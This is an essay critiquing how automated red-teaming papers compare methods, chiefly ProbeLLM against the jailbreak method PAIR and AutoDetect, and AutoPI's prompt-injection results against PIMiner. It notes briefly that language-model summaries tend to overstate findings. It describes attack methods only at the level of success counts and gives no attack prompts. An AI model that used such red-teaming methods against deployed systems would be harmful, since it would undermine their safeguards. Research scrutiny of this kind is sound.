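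Huang and colleagues put the cost of a ProbeLLM question at under $0.10, including the judge and tools, so 500 questions would cost less than $50. If the other methods cost the same, ten runs of all three would cost at most $1,500. Cheng and colleagues found that PAIR cost three times as much as the other methods they tested, and the same ratio here would raise the total to about $2,500. If ProbeLLM found more distinct failure modes in most of those runs, the broader claim would hold for this target. If it kept its higher error rate but found no more modes, its advantage would be that it produces more examples of weaknesses the other methods also find.

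## What does a disclaimer about different objectives change for the reader?

A disclaimer about different objectives rules out only the conclusion that the winning method is better overall, so the reader still has to check almost everything else. In their disclaimer about ProbeLLM's comparison, Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as "a reference point rather than a strict competitor" because it optimises attack success, not coverage of failure modes. They add that they don't mean to diminish the earlier methods' contributions.

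The disclaimer appears in Appendix D, at the start of the baseline details. The main text refers readers there for implementation details but doesn't mention a caveat, and it reports that ProbeLLM "consistently outperforms" AutoDetect and PAIR. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues claim that ProbeLLM reveals a broader, cleaner and more fine-grained picture of failures than static benchmarks and earlier automated methods. Many readers will see these claims without reading the appendix.

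### Which claims the disclaimer limits

Huang and colleagues use the word "outperforms" and cite ProbeLLM's higher error rates in the same sentence. The word is acceptable as shorthand for those rates, but the disclaimer rules out reading it as a claim that ProbeLLM is the better method.

The disclaimer more seriously weakens their interpretation of PAIR's noisy and uneven clusters as a sign of "poorly structured failure modes". PAIR doesn't try to produce a structured set of failure modes, so the clusters are not evidence that it performs badly on its own objective.

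The claim in the abstract combines two comparisons, and the disclaimer applies to only one of them. The other, with static benchmarks, has decent support. On Llama-3.1-8B, the failures from existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters and ProbeLLM's formed 19, with about 240 clustered failures in each set. ProbeLLM also produced more clusters on the three other targets in that test.

The comparison with earlier automated methods has much weaker support, for reasons that the disclaimer doesn't mention. The paper gives no cluster counts for PAIR or AutoDetect. The sentence in the abstract also begins "Across diverse benchmarks and LLMs", but only ProbeLLM was tested on all 12 target models, while the two baselines were tested only on Llama-3.1-8B. In the paper's conclusion, Huang and colleagues claim a broader picture only in comparison with static benchmarks, and the results support that narrower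 claim.

The difference in objectives also explains less of AutoDetect's result than of PAIR's. The disclaimer covers both methods but gives only PAIR as an example. AutoDetect looks for weaknesses across many topics, which is fairly close to what ProbeLLM does, so a reader has more reason to check how the researchers adapted it before attributing its lower error rate to a different objective.

The disclaimer also states that the comparison took place "under comparable settings", which is true of the target and the generator but not of the starting questions, budgets or stopping rules.

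### Four conclusions a reader might draw

| Conclusion | What would support it | After the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM had a higher error rate than PAIR in this test | accurate records and one definition of error rate | stands |
| ProbeLLM is better at producing a high error rate | equal starting questions, tools and budgets, on several targets | not ruled out, but not established |
| ProbeLLM is better at its own purpose, finding failure modes | failure modes counted for both methods at equal sample size | not ruled out, but not tested |
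| ProbeLLM is better overall | a lead on every measure that matters, or agreed weights | ruled out |

Only the first conclusion is a plain report of the results. The second is a prediction about another test, and it depends on how well the researchers matched the settings.

The third is easy to confuse with the second because readers tend to assume that a paper evaluates its method on its intended purpose. Error rate is not the stated objective of either method. Readers learn from the disclaimer that the comparison doesn't test PAIR's purpose, but they don't learn that error rate doesn't properly test ProbeLLM's purpose either.

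A reader might also draw the opposite conclusion, that PAIR is poor at what it was built for. The disclaimer is useful here because it warns against judging an attack method by the share of its questions that fail.

### What a disclaimer cannot repair

Suppose two methods are equally likely to succeed on each attempt, but one has a much higher attack success rate (ASR) because it makes more attempts at each goal. If the researchers add a true disclaimer that the methods have different objectives, the gap remains, and a reader may now attribute it to the objectives when it comes entirely from the number of attempts.

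A disclaimer also doesn't fix an unsuitable measure. If a method stops at its first failure, its error rate leaves out any further failures it could have found, so the rate doesn't measure search quality even when a note explains the method's objective. The researchers would have to change the budget or the measure, or at least publish enough detail for readers to estimate the effect.

A developer can still learn a good deal from ProbeLLM's error rates if they want a large supply of questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets wrong and plan to run ProbeLLM much as Huang and colleagues did. They don't need to know whether the search, the tools or the starting questions produced those rates.

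It also matters which method a difference in settings favours, because the winner's lead is more convincing if the difference favours the loser. AutoPI's Seed-Exploit strategy broke more AgentDojo scenarios than PIMiner at equal cost, even though PIMiner had built its strategy library on that benchmark and against that target. With ProbeLLM, the choice of error rate favours the winner, so a similar caveat weakens the result.

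### A warning beside the results

Damianakis and Psounis begin their ASR section by stating that two of the methods they compare with AutoPI are trained before the attack and AutoPI is not. They write that "Every ASR in this section must be read with this in mind." Their main results table marks each method as trained or untrained, so a reader who skips the text still sees the difference.

The warning is also specific enough to check. PIMiner built its released library on 20 of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, so Damianakis and Psounis report results on the other 21 separately. Readers can subtract these from the totals for all 41 to get the results for the 20.

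| Method | All 41 scenarios | The 21 outside PIMiner's training set | The 20 in PIMiner's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Climbing the Hill | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| AutoPI, Full | 14 | 10 | 4 |

Although AutoPI moves from last to first when the 20 scenarios PIMiner had seen are removed, the results give no sign that seeing them helped PIMiner on this benchmark. PIMiner broke seven of those 20 (35%), a smaller share than of the scenarios it hadn't seen (43%). Climbing the Hill, which never trained on the 20, also broke seven. These numbers are small, but they let readers check whether the difference in exposure mattered. Readers couldn't do the same with a statement that two methods have "different objectives".

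Damianakis and Psounis had a reason to make this warning prominent, because it helps excuse their method where a rival beats it. The disclaimer from Huang and colleagues weakens a result in their favour, so they had no such reason to emphasise it. Readers will probably find caveats like theirs harder to spot.

A paper can also present its results carefully in the body but less carefully in the abstract. In AutoPI's abstract, Damianakis and Psounis report 20% to 50% higher ASR than recent rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5. The 20% is based on AutoPI breaking 6 of 97 scenarios while two rivals each broke 5. The 50% compares the same 6 with a third rival's 4, out of the 57 scenarios that rival attempted. The results section gives these counts, but the abstract gives only the percentages.

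### Do readers keep the caveat?

Some of the best evidence that an abstract's wording affects expert readers comes from a randomised trial in medicine, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014). The researchers chose abstracts with favourably worded conclusions from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome, and wrote a neutral version of each. Of 300 clinicians, half read an original abstract and half a neutral one. Those who read an original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

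The effect is modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The trial tested favourable wording, not the position of a disclaimer, so it doesn't show how many readers would miss a caveat in an appendix. The favourable wording also made clinicians keener to read the full article, which would make them more likely to find a caveat. Still, these were specialists reading about their own field, and there is no obvious reason why machine-learning researchers would be unaffected by such wording.

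Citations can lose caveats too. *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one claim about a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Of the citations to primary data, 94% went to papers whose data supported the claim and 6% to papers whose data weakened it. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as fact. The study covers one claim in one field, so it shows how such distortion happens but not how common it is. The equivalent here would be a later paper that cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that ProbeLLM beats PAIR.

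An early citation avoids this mistake. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends ProbeLLM's approach to AI agents. It credits ProbeLLM with explaining wrong answers and organising them into failure modes, and doesn't repeat its results against PAIR and AutoDetect. But seven of ProbeLLM's eleven authors also worked on ProbeAgent and presumably know the limits of their own comparison, so this citation is little evidence of how other researchers will cite ProbeLLM.

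A growing share of readers may encounter a paper through a language model's summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. The summaries tended to drop limits on scope, which are the kind of detail a disclaimer about objectives provides. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human ones. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in that study, so the rates may no longer hold.

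Some papers don't discuss validity at all. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. It found that 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only argued that their design captured users' needs better. Most articles had only one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review covers benchmarks, not search methods, so it doesn't estimate how often comparisons like ProbeLLM's carry a disclaimer. Still, Huang and colleagues were more open than many researchers who introduce benchmarks.

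### Candour or excuse?

There is a good case for including an imperfect comparison with a disclaimer. An error rate of 75% means little on its own, and results for two familiar methods give readers some sense of scale. If researchers could publish only perfectly matched comparisons, those proposing a new kind of objective would often have nothing to compare it with. The disclaimer is also fair to Chao and colleagues, who never presented PAIR as a way to map a model's mistakes on school subjects.

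The argument against relying on a disclaimer is that it takes little effort to write. Researchers who call a baseline a reference point have less reason to tune it, match its budget or check that the adapted version works. They can still publish the comparison table and claim that their method outperforms the baseline. If a critic objects that the baseline was weak, they can reply that they never meant it as a competitor. McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 79% of the articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, and a disclaimer about different objectives would not have made those baselines stronger.

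The second argument is a reason to demand better disclaimers, not to drop them. A vague disclaimer protects the researchers from criticism without helping the reader much. If the disclaimer gives the budget and the direction of the likely bias, a reader can check it and criticise the researchers if it is wrong.

### Writing a specific disclaimer

*AIChilles* (2026) offers another useful example. It describes a search for weaknesses in software that AI has evolved from an earlier version. Every method in its comparison had six hours and was measured by the number of distinct weaknesses it found. The baselines also received the test parameters that AIChilles had worked out in its first stage. The paper explains that the comparison therefore tests how well each method searches, not how well it discovers parameters. Readers know what was equal and which part of the system the result concerns.

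In *ProbeAgent*, Huang and colleagues report that the number of failure groups fell from 35 to 6 between two versions of the model GLM, and immediately caution that such counts are "not matched comparisons". The caveat is needed because the search had collected 72 failures from the older version and only 11 from the newer one. They also refer readers to a better comparison, in which every model made 18 attempts at the same set of tasks, although its intervals are wide (a failure rate of 22% has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 45%).

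*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) studies whether a model's internal states reveal where its reasoning goes wrong. In one table, each claim is only as broad as the experiments support. The table also records failed and inconclusive comparisons. An improvement smaller than a stated margin counts as a failure even if it is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the researchers can't present a trivial gain as a success.

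Huang and colleagues could have applied the same approach to ProbeLLM with a disclaimer like this one:

PAIR is designed to make the target fail on a given goal, AutoDetect looks for weaknesses topic by topic, and ProbeLLM looks for recurring failure modes. All three used GPT-5.2 as the generator and Llama-3.1-8B as the target. ProbeLLM ran 100 simulations per dataset. PAIR and AutoDetect each ran 200 short trials from different starting questions, with no common limit on calls to the target. The table compares error rates, a measure that favours ProbeLLM because its search returns to questions that have already produced failures. The error rates do not show that ProbeLLM finds more failure modes than PAIR or AutoDetect, or that it is better at reaching a given goal.

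This version is about twice as long as the original and belongs directly under the table of error rates. The full settings can stay in the appendix. The abstract only needs to replace its current sentence with a shorter one that claims no more than the results support, such as "ProbeLLM found more failure clusters than static benchmarks on four target models, and had a higher error rate than adapted versions of PAIR and AutoDetect on one."
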